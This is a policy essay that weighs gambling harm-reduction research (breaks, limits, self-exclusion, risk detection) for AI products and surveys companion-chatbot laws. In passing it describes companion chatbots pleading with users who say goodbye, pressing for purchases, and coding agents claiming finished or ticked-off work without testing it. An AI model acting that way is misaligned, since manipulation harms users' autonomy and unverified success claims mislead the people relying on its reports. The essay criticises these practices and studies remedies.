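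Older evidence from Australia is less favourable to speed limits. In 2000, a regulator in New South Wales proposed slower reels, a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10, and a ban on machines that accept large banknotes. *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines* (Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker, 2001), funded by the gaming industry, tested all three changes in Sydney clubs and hotels. Slower reels made no observable difference to how people played, but both problem and recreational gamblers enjoyed the machines less. Problem gamblers in focus groups expected to adapt partly by staying longer.

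The lower maximum bet did better. People on the $1 machines played for less time, made fewer bets, lost less money, and drank and smoked less, according to Harris and Griffiths. But of the 497 people with data on their bets, only about 17 (3.5%) had bet more than a dollar. The share was 7.5% among problem gamblers and 2.3% among recreational ones. A $1 limit is therefore fairly well targeted, but the experiment's result may depend on a handful of heavy bettors. The players also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

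Online casinos offer the same basic game under many themes. Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, tested whether this keeps people playing and found that it did not. They had 990 British slots players each earn £5 by retyping distorted codes. The players could keep the money or bet it at 30p a spin on a fixed sequence of results that would use it all up after 100 spins. The game was simpler than a commercial slot and had no free spins, but it followed the British rules on speed and celebration.

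A choice of four themes had no clear effect on how long people played. The average player made 18 spins, and about a quarter made none. The researchers had excluded people with high scores on a problem gambling questionnaire to protect them, so the result may not hold for the people regulators worry about most.

The same paper discusses Auer and Griffiths's analysis of more than 40,000 customers of an online casino. Eight game features explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made. This suggests that a rule about one feature will usually have a modest effect on the average player, though the effect on a small group could be much larger.

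### A delay before the next try

The operator of a generative product can't complete the hourly-loss formula because it knows what users spend but not what the output is worth to them. For example, someone who makes 30 clips an hour at 40 cents each spends $12 an hour, but how much of that she loses depends on how much she values the clips.

Another spin on a slot machine loses money on average, so a slower game saves money for players who don't stay longer to compensate. But for many users of an image generator, another try is worthwhile, and a general delay would slow them down along with the users who would be better off stopping.

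Suppose an image generator made everyone wait ten seconds before each regeneration. At a 20% success rate, a usable picture takes five tries on average, so a designer would wait four times, or 40 seconds. If she earns $60 an hour, this adds 67 cents to the $3.00 in fees and time that each picture cost her in the earlier example. Most of the waiting would fall on users who, like her, aren't compulsive. Even if one user in 100 is compulsive and regenerates ten times as often as the others, the other 99 would do 91% of the waiting.

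The delay might not help the compulsive user much either. If he pays a flat subscription, he mainly loses time, and the roulette players with the slower game played longer. A companion chatbot that took ten seconds to answer might also seem more like a person typing.

A narrower rule could apply only after ten tries with the same prompt. The product would then pause once, for a minute, and suggest changing the prompt. At a 20% success rate, 11% of users would reach the pause through bad luck alone, so it would add an average of about six seconds per usable picture instead of 40. The timing also makes sense, because ten failures are a good reason to doubt that the same prompt will ever work.

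Users could avoid the one-minute pause by adding a comma to the prompt. The pause would annoy someone who wants 40 different logos from one description, unless the product let her request all 40 at once, which would replace 40 decisions with one. It would do almost nothing in role-play, where every message is new. A company could test the pause on a random half of its users and record how many then stop, rewrite the prompt or wait out the minute.

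Britain's bans on autoplay and simultaneous games are a poor fit for coding agents. An agent that works through a list of tasks by itself resembles autoplay, and a programmer who runs five agents resembles a gambler with five games open. But unattended work is much of what the programmer pays for. Making her approve every step, or limiting her to one agent, would remove much of the benefit to stop her losing track of the bill. Lovable pauses a long job after every 20 credits, which addresses the same problem while preserving much more of the benefit.

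### Top-ups and running totals

Someone who spends $100 on credits in an evening, $10 at a time, has to decide to pay ten times, unless an automatic top-up removes those decisions. Britain banned reverse withdrawals for a related reason. Easy access to money they had asked to withdraw tempted gamblers to continue.

The Sydney study gives some indirect evidence that small obstacles to payment reduce spending. Machines that did not accept notes above $20 brought in 42% less money, the largest fall from any single change, though players may have spent some of that money on other machines in the same venue. Blaszczynski and colleagues found no evidence that the change would reduce gambling among problem gamblers, so the lost revenue may have come mostly from people without a gambling problem.

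A ban on automatic top-ups would be hardest on people who run long jobs. An agent that ran out of credits overnight, for example, could leave a program half-finished. Companies could avoid most of this disruption by dropping automatic top-ups for personal accounts and keeping them for businesses, where someone other than the user often checks the bill. A milder rule would follow Runway's practice of leaving the feature off until the customer turns it on and chooses a monthly maximum.

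A running total of money and time would cost companies very little, since they already count credits to charge for them. A video generator could show "34 clips, $13.60, 2 hours 10 minutes" in a corner of the screen. It can't show a true net position, because the company doesn't know what the clips are worth. The number of downloads is a rough substitute. If the user has downloaded three of the 34 clips, she has paid $4.53 per download.

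Britain's experience suggests that displaying time and spending to AI users would have a small effect. Slots players already reported high awareness of both before the display became compulsory, and that did not change afterwards. AI users might learn more from a spending total, because many of them pay in credits or by the token and have only a vague idea of the price. Subscribers who pay a flat fee would learn only how long they had used the product. For agents, the clock should count only the time the user spends giving instructions and checking results. Otherwise, a night of unattended work would be shown as eight hours of use.

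### Success rates and claims of success

A casino can state a slot machine's exact return to player because the game's designers fixed the odds. How it words that figure still matters. "This game returns 95% of stakes" and "this game keeps 5p of every £1 you stake" describe the same game, but the second states the player's loss directly.

Publishing a success rate for an AI product is harder, even if the company uses downloads as a sign of success. Suppose half of all requests are easy and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 5% of the time. The overall rate is 42.5%, which suggests that a user needs between two and three tries on average, but a user with a hard request needs 20. The overall rate would mislead the users who are most likely to regenerate repeatedly.

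Separate rates for different kinds of request, such as landscapes and pictures with legible text, would be more useful. Newcomers would gain most, because experienced users already have a sense of what the model can do. A company could inflate its figures by making people download a clip before they can view it at full size, so someone outside the company would need to check how it counts. Showing each user her own record, such as "You have kept one in nine of your clips this month", would be cheaper and harder to distort. Either kind of figure could still backfire if a user reads "one in five" after six failures and decides that a success is due.

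Britain's ban on celebrating losses disguised as wins works because the software can compare the stake with the payout. A coding agent can't make that comparison, but it has a record of which checks it has run. A similar rule for AI would forbid an agent to announce that a program is finished, or to mark a task with a green tick, unless it had tested the result. If it hadn't, it would have to report something like "Changed six files. Did not test payments with a declined card."

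People who do not read the code would benefit most from this, since they depend on the agent's summary. An experienced programmer would get a list of what to check instead of a cheerful sentence. However, running the tests takes time and tokens, and for a throwaway script the user may prefer to try it herself. The rule should therefore allow untested work as long as the agent labels it as untested.

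Companies could also satisfy the rule with trivial tests. An agent that checks only whether a page loads could truthfully report that all tests passed, and the user might then trust the program more. Naming the tests reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Pictures and stories usually contain nothing to verify, so for them the rule would do little more than ban celebratory effects such as confetti.

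### Offers aimed at one person

Gambling companies also vary the product by customer. On 9 October 2026, New York's gambling regulator formally proposed a rule that would stop companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers, as Pearson (2026) reports in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*. The rule would apply to every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks, according to Tupikova (2026) in *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*.

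Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets* describes an earlier draft that would have banned AI for personalised promotions and suggested bets but still allowed companies to use it to look for signs of problem gambling. This exception matters because the same records can serve both purposes. If a customer doubles his deposits in a fortnight, a company can use that information to send him a bonus or to ask whether he is all right.

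A betting company's safeguards can conflict with its marketing. While Pearson was testing safeguards for problem gamblers at DraftKings, the company sent him a stream of promotional offers. One leading advocate of reform nevertheless dismissed New York's proposed rules as "the appearance of reform". A ban that covered only AI would also be easy to get around, because companies could use simpler software, such as a program that sends a free bet to anyone who has not logged in for three days.

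An AI company may know far more about a customer than a bookmaker does. A companion chatbot could learn that a user's marriage is ending, that he is alone on Sunday evenings and that he bought gems after his last argument with his wife. A rule against personalised inducements would stop the company from using this information to time a discount or word an email asking him to come back. It could still send everyone the same offer. The company would lose some sales, and some users would miss discounts they would have welcomed.

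The rule would have to allow ordinary personalisation, because people use these products to get answers that fit their circumstances. It could apply only to messages that urge the user to return, stay or spend. It would then prohibit a discount timed to arrive an hour after the user deleted the app, but allow a warning that credits are running low or a reminder the user had asked for.

Inducements that a model writes during a conversation are the hardest to police. When a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the company's marketing department may not have approved the sentence. The company would need to test the model itself, and a regulator could do the same by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells. Users who want to leave would lose nothing if these replies stopped, and others could still keep talking.

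## Limits, breaks, warnings and self-exclusion

A rule on spin speed changes the game for every player. Other measures apply to one person's account, such as a message, a forced break, a spending limit or a ban that the gambler has requested. Unlike a general rule, they can respond to how long someone has already played or hold people to an earlier decision. AI companies have begun to offer similar tools, mostly the mildest ones.

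### Messages during play

A pop-up message interrupts the game, then disappears or stays until the player clicks. It may show how long the player has been gambling, correct a mistaken belief about the odds, or ask whether the player is still in control. New Zealand requires gaming machines to show a pop-up at least every 30 minutes during continuous play.

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers and found that the messages had an effect of about half a standard deviation on behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). If the results followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the messages would have gambled with more restraint than about 69% of the comparison group.

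This is probably too optimistic for gambling at home. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, their results varied widely, and only two followed people afterwards, for a week or two. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which automated messages stopped people gambling in only a very small proportion of cases.

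OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. They appear during long sessions, and users can dismiss them. Character.AI had announced a similar notice, shown after an hour of use, in December 2024. Some laws now require such reminders. Neither company appears to have published evidence that its reminders shorten sessions, although either could find out within weeks by switching them off for a random group of users.

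A timer treats a programmer who is about to fix a bug the same way as someone who meant to be asleep an hour ago. It might be more useful to remind users of their own plans, with a message such as "You planned to stop at midnight. It is now 12:20." The evidence from gambling is mixed. In laboratory studies that Bjørseth and colleagues cite, people were more likely to keep to a spending limit if a message reminded them of it. But *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a test at a gambling venue in which personalised feedback did not help people keep to their limits.

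In a companion app, reminders to stop should come from the app rather than the character. If a character the user loves says it is time to stop, the user may feel rejected or stay to talk about it.

### Forced breaks

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, used to lock online players out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. In spring 2020, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly assigned 21,129 of its players to keep this break or get a different version, and recorded how soon they bet again after the break ended. The table shows three groups whose breaks differed only in length.

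| Forced break | Median further wait | Wait exceeded after a quarter of breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes |

Players were typically away for about two minutes in total when the break lasted 90 seconds, and for more than 21 minutes when it lasted 15 minutes. Showing players their wins and losses during the break made no clear difference to how soon they returned, but adding a log-out button lengthened the wait by about 24%.

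In the Norwegian trial, players did not bet more in the hour after a longer break. An earlier experiment had suggested that breaks might backfire, as 141 students reported stronger cravings after an eight-minute break from simulated blackjack than after a shorter break or none.

The trial had no group without breaks, and the researchers could not see whether players used another site during the 15-minute breaks. The main comparison also did not cover total losses over weeks. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a fraction of the effect remained once everyone returned to 90-second breaks, mainly among players who had received many long breaks. Long breaks therefore seem to interrupt a session without teaching most people to take breaks on their own.

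ChatGPT's reminder doesn't make users wait. A 15-minute break every hour might suit a companion app that people use for entertainment, but it would be unreasonable for a programmer with a deadline. A coding tool could instead let users turn on breaks in advance, and block new instructions during a break while the agent finishes what it has already started. Users shouldn't be able to turn the breaks off during a session, since that is when they will want to.

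The greater danger is that a lock could shut out someone in distress. A person who has just written about suicide needs a way to get help immediately, so any lock would have to leave emergency support available.

### Limits that gamblers may choose

A deposit limit caps how much a gambler can pay into an account in a day, week or month. It is a form of pre-commitment, which means setting a binding limit before a session starts, when people can usually judge better what they can afford. The European Commission recommends that customers be able to lower a limit immediately but have to wait at least 24 hours to raise one.

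Few people set limits unless asked, and asking does not necessarily reduce their losses. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 new slots customers of a Finnish gambling site for 90 days. The site randomly chose whether and when to prompt each customer to set a limit.

| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Of these, later raised or removed it |
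|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 41% |
| During registration | 45.0% | 31% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39% |

The prompts made people much more likely to set limits, but prompted and unprompted customers lost about the same amount. Losses did not clearly differ among the most active tenth of customers either.

One reason may be that many customers gambled too little for a limit to make much difference. The median customer gambled on three days, and more than a quarter never came back after the first. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. On average, the prompts led about 29 in every 100 customers to set a limit they would not otherwise have set. If those 29 were typical customers and the limit cut their losses by a tenth, the whole group's average loss would fall by only 3%.

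People can also choose limits that do not restrain them. *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2022) reported that about half of the regular bettors with a deposit limit had raised it in the past year. For 37%, the limit was at least twice what they usually deposited. Each limit applied to only one betting company, so a customer who reached it could open an account with another.

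Hing and colleagues tested text messages encouraging bettors to set limits. The messages had no effect over four weeks, but 18% of the people without a deposit limit set one, whether or not they had received messages. The researchers suspect that answering the first questionnaire made people think about their betting. If so, asking people a few questions about their habits may work better than giving them advice. The trial could not test this explanation because every group answered the questionnaire.

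The amount people first see when setting a limit also influences what they choose. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, asked 2,114 adults to set a deposit limit in an online experiment. Those who saw a £50 default set limits averaging £57 to £62, compared with £77 to £80 for those who saw an empty box. Nobody was gambling, so the experiment does not show that defaults reduce losses. In a test with real customers, removing high suggested amounts led people to set limits nearly 50% lower, but only 4% used the tool, according to the team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools Part 1* (2021).

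The Australian state of Victoria tried voluntary limits on physical gambling machines. Its YourPlay scheme gave gamblers a card that tracked their play and let them set limits on time and money, though they could keep playing after reaching a limit. *Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that the cards accounted for 0.01% of machine turnover in hotels and clubs, although similar schemes suggested that 1% to 5% was achievable.

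The evaluators sent researchers to sign up for YourPlay as ordinary customers, and 119 of their 157 attempts failed because staff gave them no card, only a loyalty card, or a card that didn't work. In ten visits, staff discouraged the researcher from joining. About a quarter of the gamblers who used YourPlay said it made their limits easier to keep. The low uptake is therefore poor evidence against limits themselves, but it shows what can happen when a scheme depends on businesses that lose money if it succeeds.

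### Limits that everyone must have

In 2016 Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, began requiring every customer to set a monthly loss limit of no more than 20,000 kroner, about €1,700. The government extended the requirement to the country's horse-betting monopoly in 2021. Germany caps deposits at €1,000 a month across all its licensed gambling sites. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 30 European countries had some kind of mandatory limit, though several let customers choose any amount.

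Binding limits are likely to work better than optional ones because they reach people who would never sign up, and a gambler can't remove them in the middle of a losing streak. Marionneau and colleagues cite Canadian account data in which people with binding limits cut their spending more than people with limits they could exceed. In the Norwegian break trial, the number of breaks jumped on 1 May, when the monthly limits reset and heavy gamblers who had used up their allowance could return. The limits had evidently kept some of them off the site.

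This evidence doesn't show how much harm mandatory limits prevent. The Canadian gamblers chose their type of limit, so those with binding limits may have been more determined to cut down. Problem gambling in Norway fell between surveys in 2019 and 2022, but the pandemic and other reforms happened in the same period. No trial appears to have randomly assigned gamblers to mandatory or optional limits and compared their total losses.

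A binding limit also affects only the gambling it covers. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that in a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few said they had gambled with other companies after reaching their limit. But a survey of the company's own customers could have missed people who had left for another site. In a review of earlier research, Delfabbro and King cautioned that higher-risk gamblers might move to less regulated companies if a scheme required them to set limits.

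Australian authorities have been moving towards compulsory schemes. Victoria made YourPlay limits mandatory at Melbourne's Crown casino, where a gambler who reaches a limit cannot use a machine for 24 hours or seven days (Lily D'Ambrosio, *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm*). The rule doesn't stop them from using machines in pubs. A bill introduced in the Australian Capital Territory in October 2026 would require every poker machine player there to have a verified account and a loss limit (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*), but Canberra's gamblers could still cross the border to play in New South Wales.

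### Limits on AI accounts

Some AI products that charge by use, including Runway and GitHub Copilot, already let customers cap extra spending. These caps mainly protect people from surprise bills. A company would need to delay any increase in the cap by 24 hours, as the European Commission recommends for gambling, to restrain someone who keeps raising it late at night.

The wait for an increase would be a serious problem for a developer whose website has just failed. Business accounts could avoid it by letting a second person approve the increase. Freelancers often work alone, so they might need an emergency allowance set in advance. Companies could also prefill a modest default cap, since people seem to choose lower limits when they start from a low figure.

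Someone who chats all night on a flat-rate subscription needs a time limit, because a spending cap won't reduce their use. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* reports that one systematic review found limits on money worked better than limits on time. But money is the main thing gamblers lose. If a companion app harms its users mostly by keeping them awake, a time limit addresses the harm more directly.

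The firmest limits so far apply to children. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced a month earlier, let parents set hours when a teenager can't use it. These rules depend on knowing users' ages, so a teenager who lies about theirs may escape them. No published study appears to have measured how either change affected teenagers' total use of chatbots.

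Adults who reach a limit on one chatbot can open a rival's, and those with a powerful enough computer can run a freely available model at home, where no company can enforce a limit. Germany can cap deposits across gambling sites because licensed companies report to a central system, but AI companies have no comparable system.

However, switching products may be harder for an AI user than for a gambler. One online slot is much like another, but someone who switches companion apps leaves behind a character and months of shared history. A limit on one companion app might therefore work quite well. A limit on one chatbot would do less for someone who compulsively asks factual questions, since many other chatbots can answer them.

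### Self-exclusion

Gamblers who self-exclude ask to be turned away for months or years, either by a single venue or company or through a central register. Britain's online register, GAMSTOP, lets people choose six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel before the period ends. Every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain must take part, so one registration covers them all, but it doesn't cover unlicensed sites.

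People who self-exclude often improve, but many try to get round the ban. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes one study in which problem gambling symptoms fell after six months, although a fifth of participants tried to breach their exclusion. In a scheme covering several venues, about a third of participants gambled at a venue that was supposed to exclude them. Another study found that many people banned from casinos visited casinos in neighbouring jurisdictions.

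It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the ban causes. People tend to exclude themselves when things are going badly and they have decided to change, so some would have cut down anyway. In a randomised trial, a seven-day exclusion from gambling sites reduced cravings but did not change how much people gambled in the short term. Longer bans may do more. In a study of online poker players, those who had excluded themselves spent less time and money a year after the ban ended than similar players who had not. But heavy gamblers who had chosen bans of less than three months showed no difference in spending.

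Deleting a chatbot app is a weak form of self-exclusion because the user can reinstall it within a minute. Among the Reddit users Shen and colleagues studied, deleting the app failed about as often as it worked. A company could offer stronger self-exclusion by closing the account for a period the user chooses and refusing new accounts with the same phone number or payment card. This would give people who had already decided to quit some protection against relapse.

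Self-exclusion that covered every AI company would require a shared register like GAMSTOP, and every company would have to check its users' identities. Millions of people would lose anonymous access to chatbots so that a much smaller number could exclude themselves. The register would also contain sensitive information, since few people would want an employer to know that they had used an AI companion compulsively.

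Gamblers don't usually need a casino for work, but a programmer may need a coding agent, and a student may need to write an essay with the same chatbot that keeps him up at night. They would need to exclude themselves from certain uses or hours instead of the whole product. A company could block a personal account after 11 p.m. and leave the work account open, or turn off role-play but keep everything else. Uses are easy to separate when they belong to different apps, but harder to separate in a general chatbot, where a determined user could get around a block on role-play by describing it as research for a novel.

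A sudden ban can also be painful in a way that a casino ban usually isn't. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users wrote that they had lost a partner, and moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted suicide prevention resources. A voluntary lock is less of a shock because the user chooses it, but a companion app could still let people pick the date, save their conversations and reduce their hours over a few weeks first. It is unknown whether a gradual exit works better than an immediate one, and some people would use it to put off leaving.

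### Spotting risky use

Gambling companies with customer accounts can check for signs of risky gambling before anyone asks for help. Norway's horse-betting monopoly uses an algorithm that places every customer in one of four risk groups each day, based on days played, bets, losses and loss limits. Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen (2025), in *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, compared the loss limits of 104,413 customers in 2021 with their risk ratings in 2023. Of the customers with limits of up to 5,000 kroner a month, 2% were rated moderate or high risk at some point in 2023, compared with 46% of those with limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner.

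The prediction is partly circular because the algorithm uses changes in limits. Heavy gamblers also choose high limits, so the figures don't show that a lower limit would have protected them. The figures do suggest a company can learn something from the limit a customer picks. Ivanova and colleagues similarly found that people who raised or removed a limit lost more than people who left theirs alone.

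Norsk Tipping used such data to select three matched groups of 1,003 high-spending customers, and assigned them at random to a phone call, a letter or no contact. The callers encouraged people to think about their gambling and helped those who wanted to change. Over the next year, expected losses fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group that was not contacted, according to *Reaching Out to Big Losers*. Phone calls are the most promising measure in this section that leaves the decision to the gambler, but they are expensive, and the company that made them was state-owned.

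Without reading any conversations, an AI company could look for similar patterns in its records, such as a user repeatedly dismissing reminders, raising a spending cap at 3 a.m., or deleting and reinstalling the app four times. But a nurse on night shifts may also chat at 3 a.m. without having a problem. Reading the conversations would often make the difference clear, since some users say outright that they can't stop.

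Reading conversations is much more intrusive than counting bets, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes. OpenAI has already used a language model to look for emotional dependence in samples of conversations. A company can estimate how common a problem is without identifying anyone, but it has to identify a user to help them.

Even a good detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. If one user in 100 were compulsive, and a detector caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, it would flag 575 of every 10,000 users. Only 80 of those would be compulsive, or about one in seven. With that error rate, a company could reasonably ask flagged users whether they wanted to set a limit, but it shouldn't lock their accounts. Letting users choose whether to have their conversations checked would protect privacy but miss people who don't think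 they have a problem.

### Who is responsible for stopping

The gambling industry calls most of these measures "responsible gambling" tools. *Mapping Youth Awareness of Sports Betting Advertising* describes critics' concern that this name shifts responsibility to the bettor and absolves the company that sells a potentially harmful product. A company can point to its deposit limits when a customer loses everything, even if it designed the game to keep him playing and made the limits hard to find.

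Bjørseth and colleagues describe two main camps in the dispute. Supporters of the Reno Model, historically the more influential framework, want companies to give gamblers good information and interfere as little as possible. In their view, "the ultimate decision to gamble or not lies with the gambler". Supporters of a public health approach want governments to reduce harm across the whole population, including through mandatory loss limits and breaks. They accuse the Reno camp of starting from a libertarian ideology and failing to protect people as gambling spread.

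The best argument for optional tools is that most gamblers come to no serious harm. In Norway's 2022 survey, 0.6% of the population were problem gamblers and another 2.3% were at moderate risk. A strict cap restricts everyone else to protect this minority. *One size does not fit all* adds that a single cap may be too high to protect people on low incomes and needlessly strict for the rich, and suggests basing limits on income.

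These percentages include people who never gamble, so they understate the risk to regular machine players. Many customers don't mind firm limits. Four fifths of the Norsk Tipping customers in the survey approved of the company's cap, and about six in ten participants in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment supported a mandatory deposit limit. Making a limit mandatory can therefore be consistent with respecting the majority.

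The trials also weaken the claim that offering tools is enough. Few people use them, many who do can raise their limits, and persuading more people to sign up has not clearly reduced losses. The critics are right that adding a settings page does not fulfil a company's duty. But optional tools may still help the people who want them, and Norsk Tipping's phone calls suggest that a company can do much more without forcing anyone to stop.

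The case for leaving adults free to choose is stronger for AI products than it is for gambling, because heavy use is often worthwhile and no amount of money or time reliably marks the point where it becomes harmful. This is a reason not to impose general caps on adults, but it does not justify a company making its product harder to leave. If a companion app shows a break reminder after an hour but answers the user's goodbye with a plea to stay, the user has to resist pressure that the company could remove.

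## How the law treats compulsive design in AI products

Gambling regulators can act only on what the law defines as gambling, and paid AI generation usually falls outside that definition. Lawmakers worried about compulsive use have therefore written separate rules for AI products. Most of these rules cover companion chatbots and protect only children.

### Payment, chance and prize

Many jurisdictions treat an activity as gambling if people pay to take part, chance affects the result, and they can win a prize. Someone who pays 40 cents for an AI-generated video clip meets the payment condition, but a subscriber who can make further attempts at no extra charge might not.

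Whether a product meets the second condition depends on how much chance the law requires. In Britain, a game that mixes chance and skill counts as a game of chance, while in many American states it depends on which of the two matters more. A random seed makes every clip partly a matter of luck, but a good prompt improves the odds, so an American court could find it difficult to decide whether chance or skill matters more.

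Paid generation usually fails the third condition, that there be a prize. British law defines a prize in gaming as money or money's worth. A generated clip may delight the customer but have no resale value, and the company that made it doesn't buy it back. Legally, the customer has bought a service of uneven quality, as people do when they hire a wedding photographer.

A generator could become gambling if its operator added a real prize. Suppose a company charged 40 cents a clip and paid $500 to the maker of one randomly chosen clip in every 10,000. For every $4,000 customers spent, one of them would win $500, and some would presumably start making clips for the money. A marketplace where users sold rare generated characters for cash could raise the same problem.

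### What happened with loot boxes

Loot boxes forced regulators to decide whether a random digital item counts as a prize, and three European countries reached different answers.

Belgium's gambling law covers a gain of any kind, whether or not it is worth money. In 2018 the country's Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in several popular games, including *Overwatch* and *FIFA 18*, were illegal gambling. Some large publishers removed the loot boxes. But in 2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold random items, according to a check by Leon Xiao, who researches loot-box law.

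The Dutch regulator objected only to loot boxes whose contents players could trade. It fined Electronic Arts €10 million over the packs in its football game *FIFA*. In March 2022 the country's highest administrative court overturned the fine. The court held that the packs were part of a larger game that depended mainly on skill, so they were not a separate game of chance.

Britain's Gambling Commission judged that loot boxes are not gambling if players can't cash out what they win. In 2022 the government decided against extending the law to cover them and asked the industry to protect players itself. The industry published 11 principles the next year, including disclosure of the odds, but later checks of popular games found that most companies did not follow them properly.

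A definition like Belgium's comes closest to covering paid generation, since a striking picture might count as a gain, but a regulator would still have to show that making a picture is a game. The Dutch ruling suggests another defence, that one generation is often a small step in a larger piece of work. The Belgian ban and the British principles also show that a rule achieves little when nobody checks whether the thousands of apps it covers comply.

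### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly avoided the question of prizes by regulating chatbots directly. The table shows the main state laws and one federal bill as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | Rule on prolonged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users | A notice every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human |
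| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | A break reminder every three hours |
| New York's S9051B | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Minors and users of unchecked age | A ban on 12 categories of "unsafe" features |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed, main duties start in July 2027 | Minors and users of undetermined age | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
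| Federal Addictive Design Act | Introduced in July 2026, not law | Minors | A ban on "addictive design features" |

SB 243 originally followed gambling research much more closely. Its early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). This requirement would have protected adults as well as children. The draft would also have required regular third-party audits.

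As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains neither the ban on unpredictable rewards nor the audits. It kept a reminder to take a break, but only for users known to be minors. There is little evidence that such reminders shorten sessions. People injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

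Dropping the ban on unpredictable rewards was probably sensible, because the draft did not define "reward". If a good answer counts as one, a chatbot that answers some questions better than others would give rewards unpredictably, and its operator could comply only by making every answer the same quality. In addition, the Reddit users who described themselves as addicted to chatbots did not blame unpredictability.

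Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, goes much further. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets defaults for children that only a parent can change. These defaults turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17, and limit how long children can chat. The two-hour daily limit applies to all of one operator's companion chatbots combined, so a teenager with accounts at two companies could chat for four hours a day.

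Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- flattering a child excessively or simulating romantic interest
- encouraging a child to get around parental controls or hide their use

The first covers the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and the second covers a character who needs a gift of gems to stay close. Both target specific behaviour that a regulator could reproduce in a test.

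The new law also repeals SB 243's reminder for minors. The repeal has no delayed start date, so it should take effect in January 2027, but the new time limits don't begin until July. Unless operators act voluntarily, children in California could have neither protection for those six months.

New York's first law on AI companions, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, but doesn't require them to suggest a break. Operators that violate the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

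Governor Kathy Hochul signed the stricter S9051B on 28 October 2026. Its list of unsafe features includes pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

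S9051B may cover much more than companion apps. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law exempts tools for technical assistance only if they can't respond on other topics, so it might cover a coding agent that will also discuss a teenager's breakup. SB 243's definition is narrower because it covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts bots used only for purposes such as technical assistance.

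### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects adults too. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

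The ban is hard to apply to ordinary engagement tuning because it requires significant harm. In an experiment, the "one more thing" goodbye delayed people only briefly, which hardly counts as significant harm by itself. A regulator would have a better case if it could show that the same trick, repeated every night, made particular users lose sleep for months. That would require company records or a long experiment.

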